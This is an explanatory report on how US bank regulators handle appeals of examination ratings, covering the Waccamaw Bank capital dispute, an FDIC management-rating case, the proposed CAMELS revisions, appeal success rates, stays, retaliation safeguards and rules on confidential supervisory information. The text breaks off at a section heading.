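Capital is the owners' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund do. A capital rating involves judgment, because examiners must decide whether a bank has enough capital for the risks it takes. But much of the argument is about amounts, and both sides can submit valuations, contracts and accounts as evidence. Disputes about loans are similar. In case 2012-01 (FDIC, *Decision of the Supervision Appeals Review Committee*, 2012), the committee could compare a disputed loan with the written definition of a "Loss", and it upheld the examiners.

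Waccamaw Bank in North Carolina won part of a capital dispute the same year. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Review of the Failure of Waccamaw Bank* (2015), the bank bought a $110 million portfolio of home-equity credit lines in December 2010 for $99.3 million in cash and $11.2 million of bad loans. The next day it received $16.3 million from selling preferred stock, which can count as capital.

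The stock buyers had links to the seller of the portfolio, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond suspected that Waccamaw's payment for the portfolio had funded the purchase of its own shares. If Waccamaw had overpaid by, say, $16 million and got that money back for its shares, it would have had no more protection against losses than before. In June 2011 the Richmond Fed refused to count any of the $16.3 million as capital, which moved the bank from "well capitalized" to "undercapitalized" in its restated accounts for March.

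Waccamaw appealed to a review panel and then to the Richmond Fed's president, and lost both times. In January 2012 a governor in Washington let it count $8.4 million. American Banker's *N.C. Bank Wins Partial Appeal of Fed Edict* quotes the bank's president, Geoffrey Hopkins, as saying that the process cost "a lot of money" and took a year. He said the bank persuaded the Federal Reserve with documented valuations from the time of the deal, which showed that it had not overpaid. The seller had also agreed to make up the difference if the portfolio's value fell too far.

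A valuation like this can persuade a reviewer who has never visited the bank. Both the valuation and the fact it concerns are old, so even the FDIC's current rules would allow it as evidence if the bank submitted it in time.

The Federal Reserve's inspector general found serious gaps in the rules for the second and third appeals, which did not specify the standard of review, who had the burden of proof, whether reviewers could go beyond the existing record, or whether the bank could see and rebut the evidence. A senior official responsible for the disputed decision had also begun convening the first panel. The inspector general thought this looked like a conflict of interest but did not believe it had affected the result.

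The examiners' records were unreliable too. One examination report gave the size of the deal as $56 million, about half the real figure. According to another, the bank had not asked for approval, when it had sent the Richmond Fed an outline of the plan in September 2010. The Richmond Fed had replied, approving one part, a debt issue, and offering no opinion on the rest. The inspector general could not reconstruct everything because the Richmond Fed had failed to keep the emails of two retired supervisors. A bank without discovery would have even less chance of finding such mistakes.

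According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog note, the inspector general's report prompted the Federal Reserve to overhaul its appeals process, which led to the two-panel system of 2020.

Waccamaw failed despite winning its appeal. The extra capital lifted it out of the lowest capital category in January, but loan losses pushed it back by April, and the state closed it on 8 June 2012. The FDIC estimated the cost to the insurance fund at $51.1 million. The inspector general blamed the directors and managers, who had expanded the bank from 3 branches to 17 and lent heavily on commercial property just before the local market fell.

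The appeal was about whether some of the stock money was real capital. Waccamaw could have been right about that and still failed, so its failure doesn't show that the governor should have left the decision alone. A more reasonable worry is that the ruling may have kept the bank open for a few extra months while it was losing money, because a bank in the lowest category has about 90 days to recover before the authorities close it.

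### A management rating that they could not

Management ratings give reviewers much less to check. Examiners cannot calculate whether oversight is "less than satisfactory", and a bank cannot get an independent valuation of its board. The FFIEC acknowledged when it revised CAMELS in 1996 that the ratings would always be partly subjective.

SARC quoted that passage when it rejected a management appeal in March 2024. In July 2023, FDIC examiners had cut a bank's management rating from 3 to 4 while its other five components all stood at 2. According to the FDIC's *Decision of the Supervision Appeals Review Committee* (2024) in case 2023-03, the bank made four main arguments:

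- Under FDIC policy, examiners should not downgrade management unless at least one other component is also poor.
- A 4 is for banks that need immediate action to preserve their soundness, and this one did not.
- It had already corrected most of the problems.
- The examiners had acted in the middle of an examination, before they had all the facts.

The examiners answered that the bank had expanded quickly without proper controls. They cited repeated apparent violations of law, as well as weaknesses in its lending, fair-lending compliance and money-laundering controls. Outside auditors had given adverse opinions on its internal controls three years in a row.

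The committee agreed with the bank on some points. It saw "meaningful progress" and asked why the examiners had not waited two weeks for their on-site work to end. It also acknowledged that the examiners had presented no evidence that the bank needed immediate action to preserve its soundness, which is part of the official description of a 4 rating. But it said that a rating does not have to match every part of its description. It held that the bank, which had the burden of proof, had not provided enough evidence to overturn the downgrade.

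The committee may well have reached the right result, since three adverse audit opinions are strong evidence of poor management, whatever the bank's capital. But if a bank can be rated 4 without matching the whole description of that rating, the committee should have explained which parts this bank matched and why a 3 was no longer enough. The published decision lists the bank's problems without making that comparison. A bank can hardly prove that it falls outside a definition if it does not know which parts of the definition count.

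SARC decided this case before the FDIC told its final reviewers not to defer to either side. That instruction might lead a panel to compare the two ratings itself. But the burden of proof is unchanged, and so are the definitions, at least until the agencies adopt a new version of CAMELS.

### What the CAMELS proposal would change

In May 2026, the FFIEC proposed changes meant to make management ratings depend more on financial risk and less on paperwork. The law firm Debevoise's analysis, *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026), calls the changes to the management component and to its influence on the composite rating central to the reform. In a press release published by the NCUA (2026), FFIEC chair Michelle Bowman described the plan as a shift toward "transparency, quantitative factors, and predictability".

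The main change is to the definition of a 3. Weak risk management would generally justify that rating only if it resulted in "material financial risk" to the bank. The exceptions are banks with unreliable financial reporting, a failure to safeguard assets or significant violations of law. Examiners would also stop giving management "special consideration" in the composite, and a composite of 4 would require poor financial performance as well as poor management.

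Examiners would rate each component using a fixed list of factors. They could add a factor only in exceptional circumstances or because business practices had changed, and they should document and explain the addition. Findings from specialised reviews, such as information technology reviews, would affect the ratings only if they had a material financial effect or showed significant violations of law.

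The proposal would change the argument over our bank's downgrade from 2 to 3. The examiners criticized late audits and slow responses to earlier criticisms. The proposal drops "responsiveness to recommendations from auditors and supervisory authorities" from the list of factors, so the slow responses would carry less weight, although examiners might still cite them as evidence of poor oversight. Audits stay on the list, but the examiners would have to connect the late ones to a material financial risk, for example by showing that nobody had checked the commercial property loans while that business was growing fast.

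The bank could answer with evidence, such as an outside firm's review that found a sample of those loans sound. The dispute would then look more like Waccamaw's. Calculation alone would not settle it, because the proposal puts no figure on "material" and examiners could still use one of the exceptions.

The fixed list would also make it easier for banks to show that an examiner misapplied policy, which is the only error a panel can correct. The 1996 lists are open-ended, so an examiner can currently rely on an unlisted factor without breaking the rules. Under the proposal, an examiner who did so without explanation would have departed from the policy, and the bank could appeal on that ground.

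The FFIEC also asked whether it should go further, for example by saying that a poor management rating should be rare, and need extra justification, when all the other components are satisfactory. That would have helped the bank in case 2023-03, which was in this position. It would also place on examiners part of the burden of proof that industry groups tried and failed to shift to them in the appeal guidelines.

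Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* reported that the industry was asking for sharper limits on downgrades and possibly an end to management ratings. Jauquet, Denson and colleagues (2026) report in *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* that some commenters thought examiners could still count one problem twice. Double counting makes appeals harder, because a bank that disproves a finding about its loans may have to contest the same finding again under the management rating.

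Appeals of ratings that examiners gave under the 1996 definitions will presumably depend on the wording of those definitions, even if the agencies later adopt new ones.

A rating that is easier to test may also come later. The FFIEC conceded in May that bank managers might neglect controls that no longer affect their rating, and that the ratings might become less informative, though it thought this unlikely. Waccamaw is a reason to take the risk seriously. In September 2007 examiners warned the bank about its growth and found that its commercial property loans were 484 percent of its capital, but still gave it a 2 on every component. The composite rating fell to 3 only in 2009, after severe losses, and to 5 in 2010. The Federal Reserve OIG thought the examiners could have downgraded the bank in 2007.

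The proposed definition would not have prevented that, because a concentration this large can be a material financial risk before any loan goes bad. But examiners who were reluctant to act on such a warning under the old wording may be more reluctant if they think they will have to prove the risk to an appeals panel.

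## How often banks appeal and how often they win

Banks seldom appeal their ratings, and they usually lose when they do. In 2024 the OCC supervised 1,040 institutions, and its ombudsman received 11 appeals, or roughly one for every hundred banks. The ombudsman decided ten for the agency and split the other between the bank and the agency. Figures from the other three regulators are older and less complete, but banks usually lost there too.

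These numbers could mean that examiners are nearly always right or that banks have stopped bothering to appeal. The agencies do not seem to have collected the information needed to tell which.

### The OCC's recent figures

The OCC had more appeals than usual in 2024. If its recent five-year average of five appeals a year includes 2024, the other four years had about 14 appeals in total.

The OCC also gives figures for two specialised kinds of appeal. Between 2017 and 2024, banks filed 12 appeals against its decisions to refer them to other departments for suspected lending discrimination, and lost all 12. Between 2021 and 2024, they filed 30 appeals against the regulators' joint decisions on large shared loans. An interagency panel upheld about 80 percent of those decisions, so banks won around six.

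The OCC suspects that its failure to state a standard of review contributed to both results. That may be right, but the fair-lending cases have a simpler explanation. The OCC refers a case when it has "reason to believe" that discrimination occurred. This is a low standard, so a referral can be proper even if the bank did nothing wrong. There were also only 12 fair-lending appeals. If each had a one in five chance of succeeding, as the shared-loan appeals did, all 12 would still fail about 7 percent of the time.

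### Hill's figures for 1994 to 2012

Julie Andersen Hill's 2015 study, which covers all four regulators up to 2012, is still the main source for figures over a longer period. She used the summaries of ombudsman decisions that the OCC published and the committee decisions that the FDIC published. She obtained much of the rest of her material through Freedom of Information Act requests, and interviewed four current and former officials who had handled appeals at the OCC and the NCUA.

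The FDIC at first refused to tell the researcher about appeals to its division directors, but gave her a summary table after she appealed to its general counsel. The Federal Reserve also sent a table but none of the underlying decisions, so she could not check its account of the outcomes. The NCUA's review committee had been keeping its records in a cardboard box, according to an inspector general's report she cites.

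| Regulator and level | Period | Appeals | Agency upheld | Bank won fully or partly | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC, ombudsman | 1994–2012 | 157 | 90 (57%) | 63 (40%) | 4 |
| Federal Reserve, all levels | 2001–12 | 25 | 17 (68%) | 5 (20%) | 3 |
| FDIC, directors and committee | 2005–12 | 58 | 35 (60%) | 5 (9%) | 18 |
| NCUA, regional offices and committee | 2002–12 | 142 | 99 (70%) | 26 (18%) | 17 |

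Hill says that banks seldom win. At the OCC, whether that is true depends on how one counts split decisions, since the ombudsman reversed the examiners completely in 31 cases and partly in 32. Suppose our community bank had appealed its management and composite ratings of 3, and the ombudsman had restored the composite to 2 but left management at 3. Hill would presumably count that as a mixed result, though the bank would have got most of what it wanted.

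Eighteen of the 58 FDIC appeals ended without a ruling on the merits, mostly because the bank withdrew or the FDIC found the matter ineligible. Banks won at least partly in 5 of the other 40, or one in eight. For the committee alone, Hill counted 63 decisions from 1995 to 2012, but her footnotes give inconsistent results. According to one, banks won at least partly in 5, while the others imply 10, so the success rate was between 8 and 16 percent.

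Banks that appealed again after losing rarely succeeded. Six took their Federal Reserve appeals to a Reserve Bank president, and all six lost. Four of them then appealed to a governor in Washington, and one, presumably Waccamaw, won in part. The NCUA's committee issued only six decisions in 18 years. Only one credit union won, and its appeal was over a $5,000 grant reimbursement it had been refused.

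Appeals at the OCC fell from 21 in 1994 to 9 in 2012, but the number of banks it supervised also roughly halved. Assuming one appeal per bank, about 0.5 or 0.6 percent of its banks appealed in each of those years. By this crude measure, banks were more willing to appeal in 2024 than when the system was new. FDIC-supervised banks appealed much less often. In 2012, the 4,466 banks the FDIC supervised filed a total of six appeals with the division directors.

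### Newer figures

No public totals appear to exist for the Federal Reserve or the NCUA since Hill's, apart from her note that the NCUA's committee rejected at least three more appeals in 2013.

One decision by the FDIC's committee is numbered 2024-07, so unless the agency skipped a number, the committee had at least seven cases from that year. In Hill's data, it had not issued that many decisions in a year since 1998. The case numbers for 2023 go up to at least three.

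The bank won the 2023-series dispute over its chairman's loans, and the FDIC won cases 2023-03, 2024-06 and 2024-07. Four results are too few to show whether the odds have changed, and no one seems to have published a tally of all the committee's decisions since 2012. The Office of Supervisory Appeals is too new to have a meaningful success rate.

### What Hill recommended

Hill concluded that the appeals processes were "sometimes dysfunctional and seldom used". She recommended three changes, none of which would need an act of Congress:

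- A bank should be able to go straight to a permanent appeals body outside the examination function.
- That body should hear a wide range of disputes, including those behind enforcement actions to which the bank has consented, and should decide them de novo.
- Every agency should publish its appeal decisions in enough detail for banks and examiners to learn from them.

She argues that appeals should be reviewed de novo because the usual reasons for courts to defer to an agency do not apply inside one. Courts defer partly because agencies know their subject better than judges do, but the official who hears a bank's appeal is generally more senior and experienced than the examiner. Deference by courts can also keep the law uniform across the country, whereas an appeals body that defers to examiners leaves their differing answers in place, as long as each is reasonable.

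The agencies have since done some of this, but at the FDIC a bank must still normally start with the examiners' superior.

### Why so few banks appeal

In 2012 the NCUA's executive director, David Marquis, told a trade newspaper that four appeals to the review committee in ten years were a sign that the examination system was working.

Far more credit unions were dissatisfied with their ratings than disputed a finding. The Credit Union National Association surveyed credit unions that same year, and 22 percent of the 1,531 that replied were dissatisfied with their rating. Unhappy credit unions were probably more likely to reply, so the true percentage may be lower. But even if every credit union that did not reply was satisfied, about 340 were dissatisfied, and only 31 contacted an NCUA regional office that year to dispute a finding. Some of the 340 no doubt deserved their ratings, since a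 credit union is unlikely to be satisfied with a 4 even when it is accurate.

Informal settlement better explains the low success rate. Examiners may correct their clearest mistakes as soon as a bank points them out. In one of the two FDIC appeals that banks won completely, the regional office raised the management rating before the director had ruled. If most strong cases are settled this way, the final reviewers are left with the weak ones, and a low success rate is not a concern.

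The committee's results alone probably understate how often banks got something by appealing, and the FDIC's early records give this some support. In December 2003 an internal FDIC report counted 64 appeals in nine years, while Hill's figures show 43 committee decisions by then. At the time, a director who rejected an appeal had to send it on to the committee. Some of the appeals it had not decided were probably pending, withdrawn or ineligible, but banks had presumably won others at the first stage. The FDIC also gave Hill a list of 21 appeals from before 2005, and banks had won at least partly in 14 of them. She thought the list was incomplete, so the true rate may have been much lower.

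The OCC's theory that banks appeal less because reviewers seem deferential does not fit well with its own history. Samuel Golden, the first ombudsman, told Hill that he decided most appeals de novo, and about 80 percent of the OCC decisions in her data date from before 2008, the year he left. Banks still lost more often than not over the whole period. Hill also cites a 2010 article by David Zaring, who found that courts uphold agencies slightly more than two-thirds of the time, whatever the standard of review.

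Banks' chances at the OCC do seem to have fallen, though. If they still had the 40 percent chance of winning at least part of an appeal that they had in Hill's data, results as bad as those in 2024 would occur only about 3 percent of the time. The cases may have been weaker than before, or the reviewers stricter. The OCC also chose 2024 to illustrate a problem, so that year may not be typical.

In a 2010 survey, 21 percent of the credit unions that replied had wanted to appeal but had not. About two-thirds of these feared retaliation, and nearly as many thought an appeal would make no difference. More than a third of the credit unions with concerns about an examination did not know they could appeal.

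Cost also affects whether banks appeal. The OCC assumes that an average appeal costs a bank $100,000 and that winning saves it $1 million. On those figures, an appeal breaks even on average when the bank has a 10 percent chance of success, which is close to the FDIC's historical success rate. Both amounts are rough. The savings figure is based on what banks spend to fix matters requiring attention. On the cost of appealing, Larry Hattix, Golden's successor as ombudsman, told Hill that the OCC had made its process simple enough for a bank to manage without a lawyer.

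Slight evidence suggests that small banks appeal at a lower rate than large ones, as we would expect if cost deters them. Hattix estimated that community banks brought perhaps two-thirds of the OCC's appeals, but about 84 percent of the OCC's banks had less than $1 billion in assets in 2012.

### Why the success rate does not reveal the error rate

Banks have reason to contest the ratings that hurt them most, which may not be the ones most likely to be wrong. Among the disputed ratings disclosed in OCC appeals, Hill counted 79 ratings of 3, 32 of 4, 17 of 5 and 12 of 2. Of the 47 appeals about CAMELS ratings, 37 challenged the composite rating and 32 the management rating. These two ratings are also the most subjective, so banks appeal most often where it is hardest to prove a mistake.

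The success rate of appeals depends on which banks appeal as well as on how often examiners are wrong. A healthy bank that wrongly receives a 2 instead of a 1 has little reason to appeal, while a failing bank that deserves its 4 may appeal because it has little to lose.

Suppose 1,000 banks each receive one rating, 20 of them appeal, and 2 win. The success rate is 10 percent. Here are three situations that would produce it:

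| | Accurate examiners | Inaccurate examiners | Deferential reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ratings among the 1,000 | 20 | 300 | 100 |
| Appeals against wrong ratings | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Appeals against correct ratings | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Appeals that succeed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Success rate on appeal | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Error rate among all ratings | 2% | 30% | 10% |

In this example, the reviewers decide every appeal correctly both in the case with accurate examiners and in the case with inaccurate ones. The inaccurate examiners make 15 times as many mistakes, but 298 of the 300 banks they rate wrongly never appeal. In the case with deferential reviewers, 18 of the 20 banks that appeal lose, even though all 20 had wrong ratings.

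An outsider who knew only the number of appeals and their results could not tell these situations apart. They could conclude only that at least two of the 1,000 ratings were wrong, if the reviewers were right to overturn them.

### The OCC's forecast

The OCC expects its proposed Appeals Board to attract more appeals and overturn more ratings. It estimates that 5 percent of its 998 banks would appeal each year, adding 50 appeals, and that half of those would succeed. (Five percent of 998 is about 50 appeals in total, and banks already file five a year, so the increase would be nearer 45.) The OCC estimates a net benefit of about $19 million a year after subtracting the cost of the appeals and the board.

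The OCC's estimate of 50 appeals rests partly on the surveys in Hill's study, including the finding that 21 percent of credit unions wanted to appeal but did not. The OCC sensibly chose a much lower figure, 5 percent, but even that looks high. Golden travelled more than 200,000 miles in his first year to tell bankers about the appeals process and persuade them not to fear it. Yet in 1994 he decided only 21 appeals, when the OCC supervised more than 3,000 banks. The OCC now predicts a rate about eight times as high. The FDIC was more cautious in 2020, when it proposed its first separate appeals office and said it did not expect an "avalanche of appeals".

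The OCC assumes a 50 percent success rate because it expects a board that favours neither side to find for each equally often. Neutrality does not imply an even split, since a neutral board would reject all 50 appeals if the examiners had been right in every case.

The OCC also considers what would happen if examiners learned to avoid ratings that the board would overturn. In the extreme case, banks would file 25 new appeals and lose them all. The OCC thinks the savings might then be even larger, because banks would avoid both the mistaken ratings and the cost of contesting them. This is a fair point, but it means that a success rate of either 50 percent or zero could be a sign that the reform had worked.

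### Evidence that would help

The most useful evidence would come from ratings that nobody appealed. Each year an agency could pick 200 examinations at random and ask examiners from another region to rate the same banks from the files, without seeing the original ratings. If they disagreed with 20 of the 200, then about 10 percent of all ratings would be open to dispute, give or take four percentage points. The sample would include banks that are too nervous or too busy to appeal. It would not prove which examiners were right, and the second group would miss whatever the first had learned on site.

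The agencies could measure informal settlement by recording every rating that changes between the examiners' last meeting with the bank and the final report. The next stage, review by a division director, should be easier to study because the FDIC revised its guidelines in 2017 to provide for annual reports on its directors' decisions.

One way to test whether a new standard of review had made reviewers less deferential would be to give a second panel the files from old appeals, with the results removed, and ask it to decide them under the new standard. Comparing success rates before and after the change would not be enough, because banks will file different cases once they think their chances have improved.

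Only the banks that did not appeal know why. Surveys so far have relied on banks that volunteered, so a better survey would start from a random sample and follow up with the banks that did not answer. The OCC ombudsman's planned calls to banks after each examination could reveal some of the reasons, if banks answer candidly.

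## Protection during an appeal: stays, retaliation and secrecy

A contested rating normally stays in effect until the bank's appeal is over, which at the FDIC can be about nine months after the bank receives its report. Meanwhile, the bank may pay a higher insurance premium and spend money correcting things that the reviewers later find acceptable. The examiners it accused of a mistake may return for the next examination, and the bank can tell hardly anyone about the dispute.

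### Stays at the FDIC

Under the FDIC's guidelines, filing an appeal generally does not delay any supervisory or enforcement action. A bank that wants a stay, which suspends a decision's effects during the appeal, must send a written request with reasons to the director of the division that made the decision. The director generally answers within 21 days, must explain the answer in writing, and can attach conditions to a stay, such as a time limit.

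In 2026 the FDIC added that the director should weigh the potential harms of granting or refusing a stay. Granting one could leave an important risk to the bank unaddressed. Refusing one could hurt the bank if markets reacted badly to restated accounts, or if a downgrade changed how its deposits were classified. Waccamaw Bank's restated accounts, for example, remained in place for months before it won part of its capital dispute.

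One commenter wanted the new appeals office to decide on stays once a case had reached it. The FDIC agreed that this might make the decision more independent, but it left the choice with the director because a stay is "ultimately a matter of supervisory judgment". This reason is weak because the appeals panel exercises supervisory judgment every time it decides a case.

There are better reasons for the director, rather than the panel, to decide requests for a stay. These requests need a quick answer, and the panel's reviewers work part-time and may not meet for 90 days. The decision also depends on the bank's current condition, but the panel may consider only the facts as they stood when the examiners made their decision. The director has staff who follow the bank all year.

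But the timetable makes the director an awkward choice to decide on stays. Suppose our community bank asks for a stay on 5 March 2027, when it requests the director's review of its two ratings of 3. The director has until about 26 March to answer and must decide the review by 19 April, so a stay at this stage might last less than four weeks. The bank needs a stay more after 19 May, when it appeals to the panel and may have to wait until 1 October. But the director will already have upheld both ratings and, having just concluded that the bank is badly managed, will probably think it risky to suspend them.

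The FDIC could keep the speed while avoiding most of the conflict if the director decided first and the panel could change that decision.

### The OCC's proposed test

At the OCC, decisions also generally stay in force during an appeal. The ombudsman or another official can excuse a bank from complying, but only with the Comptroller's prior consent. Under the 2026 proposal, the Deputy Comptroller or the new Appeals Board would have to grant a stay on request after finding that:

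- delay would not risk immediate financial harm to a bank the OCC supervises;
- the decision would impose costs on the appealing bank before the OCC could decide the appeal; and
- delay would not harm the public interest.

Small banks would have to show less of a burden than large ones to get a stay, and the OCC expects to grant most of their requests. It classes about 609 of the 998 banks it supervises as small, so stays could become normal for most of them.

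| | FDIC | OCC now | OCC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Director of the division that made the decision | Ombudsman or another official, if the Comptroller consents | Deputy Comptroller or Appeals Board |
| Test | Weighing of potential harms | "Appropriate circumstances" | The three conditions above |
| Time to answer | Generally 21 days | None stated | None stated |

The OCC is mainly concerned about compliance spending. If examiners tell a bank to install an expensive new system at once, winning an appeal will not bring the money back, which may discourage the bank from appealing. It is less clear what a stay of a rating would involve, because the OCC does not explain whether a bank downgraded from 2 to 3 could act as though it still had a 2 while the downgrade is suspended.

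The OCC's cost estimates suggest that a stay would most benefit banks that go on to win their appeals. The OCC estimates the cost of compliance at $1 million and assumes that a stay would postpone it by about 90 days. At the OCC's discount rate of 7 percent a year, that delay is worth only about $17,000 to a bank that loses, while a bank that wins could avoid the whole $1 million if it has not already spent it.

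Stays are therefore most valuable when the appeal is strong, but neither agency's test includes the strength of the appeal. A brief review of the merits would help, because a bank with a hopeless case may appeal just to delay a correction it needs to make.

### How an examiner could retaliate without breaking a rule

Examiners have a lot of discretion over what to look at and whether to write up a weakness, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog note gives this as the reason banks worry about retaliation. The note predicts that the vast majority of examiners would try to be impartial even after a bank has criticised them.

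Suppose our bank wins its appeal and the same examiners return in January 2028. They read twice as many loan files as last time and find three with missing documents. They put this in the report, though at another bank they might only have mentioned it to the loan officer. They also criticize the minutes of the audit committee. All the criticisms are accurate, and no rule required the examiners to leave any of them out.

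The new FDIC and OCC limits on matters requiring attention should help only a little, because examiners can still use smaller weaknesses to support a low rating.

To prove retaliation, our bank would have to show that examiners treated similar banks more leniently, but it cannot see those banks' reports. The examiners could also say they looked harder because they had rated the bank a 3 the year before and it was growing quickly, and they might believe this. An examiner who thinks a bank got away with something on appeal may go through its files more carefully the next time without being vindictive.

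The OCC's proposal would define retaliation as treating a bank "differently or more harshly" than similar banks because it appealed or complained. The definition would also cover informal complaints, which is useful because most disputes begin that way. An ombudsman with access to other banks' reports could compare their treatment, which the bank cannot do itself. Motive would remain difficult to prove without written evidence.

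### What evidence there is

The evidence that banks fear retaliation is much stronger than the evidence that it happens. In the 2010 survey that Hill cites, credit unions commonly gave fear of retaliation as a reason for not appealing, but the question didn't cover whether they had experienced it. A 2011 survey by bankers' associations drew more than 1,000 replies, over 30 percent of them from banks dissatisfied with their latest examination. But a bank can be dissatisfied without having suffered retaliation, and an FDIC spokesman criticised the survey's sample.

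The individual complaints that became public are anecdotes. In 2012 the trade press reported a credit union's claim that an examiner had introduced himself as "The Liquidator", harassed its staff and retaliated when it appealed its rating. An inspector general dismissed the complaint, which could mean that nothing improper happened or that nobody could prove it. The same year, an Arkansas bank blamed a cease-and-desist order on something like personal animosity. That is an allegation of bias, which can harm a bank that has never appealed.

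Official reviews have not settled the matter. The inspectors general of all four regulators reviewed the appeals processes in 2012. Hill found their reports "far from scrutinizing" because they described the procedures, noted that few institutions appealed and offered no extensive suggestions for improvement.

The agencies could study retaliation better using files they already have. Researchers inside the OCC could take each appeal its ombudsman has decided and compare the bank's next examination with those of banks that had similar ratings, size and growth but did not appeal. If the banks that appealed consistently received more findings or longer examinations, that would be a reason to investigate. The comparison could show whether retaliation was common, but with so few appeals it would miss isolated cases.

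### Safeguards against retaliation

The FDIC forbids retaliation by any of its staff, which is broader than section 309's reference to examiners, and disciplines offenders. The ombudsman monitors how examiners treat a bank after it appeals and reports periodically to the FDIC's board. A bank can complain to its regional director or to the ombudsman, who then works with the division director to resolve the allegation. The division director's role is a weak point, because the director oversees the accused examiner and may have just ruled against the bank.

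One commenter asked the FDIC to explain how it would teach examiners what counts as retaliation, and to tell staff when it had disciplined someone for it. The FDIC kept its existing provisions. Announcing punishments internally would take little effort and need not identify the bank, although staff in a small regional office might guess which one it was.

The OCC's ombudsman contacts the bank without waiting for a complaint, first 60 days after the appeal decision and again 60 days after the next examination ends. If our bank had a national charter and received its decision on 19 April 2027, the ombudsman would call on 18 June. Little is likely to have happened by then, because the examiners would not normally have returned. If the next examination ended on 28 January 2028, he would call again on 28 March, when the bank could describe how it had gone. The OCC schedules no calls after that,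 so an examiner who wanted to retaliate could wait another year.

If the bank alleges retaliation, the ombudsman normally completes an investigation within 30 days. To prevent future retaliation, he can also recommend that the next examination exclude the staff involved in the disputed decision, but the Comptroller decides whether to exclude them. The replacements will know less about the bank and may be friends of the people they replaced, but exclusion is the only one of these safeguards that can work without proof of a motive.

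The OCC's proposal might accidentally weaken the ombudsman's power to recommend exclusion. The draft rule lists it among the steps he may take after finding that retaliation has occurred. But retaliation is most likely to show up at the next examination, and that examination would be over by the time he made the finding. The OCC should let him recommend exclusion as a precaution, as he can now.

Other parts of the proposal are stronger. The ombudsman would refer any retaliation he found to the Treasury's inspector general, who is outside the OCC. OCC staff could not discourage a bank from appealing or from taking its concerns elsewhere in the agency. If the Appeals Board overruled a decision, the OCC could not later make a substantially similar one on the same facts.

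That last rule would prevent the most obvious way to undo a successful appeal. If the board restored our bank's management rating to 2, examiners could not lower it again in 2028 over the same late audits. They could lower it if the 2027 audits were also late, because those would be new facts. The bank would only have to show that the facts were the same, which is far easier than showing what an examiner was thinking.

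The CLS Blue Sky Blog note suggests that a bank can also protect itself by hiring outside lawyers to tell the agency that an examiner was wrong, so that its managers do not have to. This may keep relations more polite, but the examiner will still know which bank hired the lawyers.

### What a bank may show its lawyers and consultants

To use a lawyer in this way, the bank has to be able to show the lawyer its examination report. When the FDIC adopted its appeal guidelines in January 2026, it said that sharing supervisory information with outside counsel for an appeal was consistent with its existing rules. A bank had to follow the usual disclosure process to share that information with consultants.

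Five months later, the FDIC proposed rewriting those rules in *Disclosure of Information* (2026). It said that banks typically need its approval before disclosing confidential information, and it listed a bank's lawyers among the people with whom the bank would no longer need approval to share it. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Mondaq's *Nofziger and Raice Recommend FDIC Modernize Rules Governing Confidential Supervisory Information* summarises an article by two lawyers who call the FDIC the "sole outlier" among the regulators for requiring permission. They argue that this delays legal advice and hurts banks facing appeal deadlines.

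A bank could reasonably rely on the January statement, which deals specifically with appeals. A cautious bank might still ask permission, but the time spent waiting would count against the 60 days it has to file.

The FDIC's proposal would settle the question by letting banks share such information with lawyers, accountants and qualifying service providers, including consultants, who sign confidentiality agreements. The OCC proposed its own changes in August. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) gives 5 October as the comment deadline for both proposals. As of early December, neither agency appears to have adopted a final rule.

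The OCC's plan has a serious drawback for appeals because service providers would have to accept OCC regulation and enforcement as if the bank itself were doing the work. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the plans, predicts that this will make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors. A lawyer might also hesitate to accuse OCC examiners of a mistake after agreeing to let the OCC take enforcement action against her. The OCC could exempt lawyers, who already have professional duties of confidentiality.

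Both agencies would also confirm that a bank's own business documents are not confidential supervisory information while the bank holds them. Our bank could then give an outside firm its audit schedule and loan files and ask whether the loans were sound. It would still need to follow the disclosure rules before showing the firm what the examiners had written about the loans. Simpson Thacher doubts that the exemption will help much with less straightforward documents, such as an internal memo that discusses a regulatory problem.

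### Why investors cannot know about the dispute

Neither agency includes investors in general on its list of people a bank may tell. The FDIC would allow disclosure to a shareholder who owns more than half of the bank's voting stock. Both agencies would let a bank inform a few potential merger partners, under strict conditions. Neither would let it tell someone who owns 5 percent of the shares or is thinking of buying them.

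The appeal itself has to stay secret because a bank that announced one would reveal that examiners had made a finding it disliked. Investors would try to guess the rating, and they might guess too low. If the bank told only some investors, they would have an unfair advantage in trading its shares.

But investors may still see the effects. If our bank's expansion stalls, its shareholders may blame the managers without knowing that a disputed rating is the reason. A bank that has to restate its accounts has a worse problem, because the damaging number is public and the bank cannot explain that it is contesting the examiners' decision that led to it. A stay would postpone the restatement until the reviewers had ruled.

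ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the OCC's plan limits heightened confidentiality to 25 years and that the FDIC's plan has a similar limit. Under either plan, the public might have to wait until 2052 to learn about a rating given in 2027.

### How agencies publish decisions

The public can read some appeal decisions with the names removed. The FDIC publishes its panel's decisions with the reasons and, potentially, any dissent. It first shows the bank the proposed redactions so the bank can object if readers might still identify it. One commenter wanted a rule against publishing any decision that could not be made anonymous, but the FDIC promised only to try to resolve a bank's concerns.

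Banks can cite published decisions, including those of the old committee, as precedent in later appeals. The FDIC plans to report annually on decisions by the panel and the division directors, and may include how many appeals succeed.

The OCC has published summaries of appeals for years, and under its proposal it would also publish redacted decisions. But the proposal does not require the ombudsman's annual public report to include how many banks alleged retaliation or how many of those allegations were correct. Bankers could better judge whether it is safe to appeal from those two numbers than from another promise that retaliation is forbidden.

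Redaction can go too far. Hill obtained a credit union decision in which the NCUA had blacked out what was probably its own general standard for a particular rating. This redaction did nothing to protect the credit union and made the decision almost useless to anyone trying to understand how the agency applied the standard.

When Hill wrote in 2015, the Federal Reserve had never released an appeal decision, and no regulator had released written decisions from the earlier stage, where the examiners' superiors hear an appeal. She called that stage a "near complete black box". She also thought appeals were most likely to provoke retaliation at that stage, because the people deciding them are closest to the examiners.

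### Whether the secrecy is worth it

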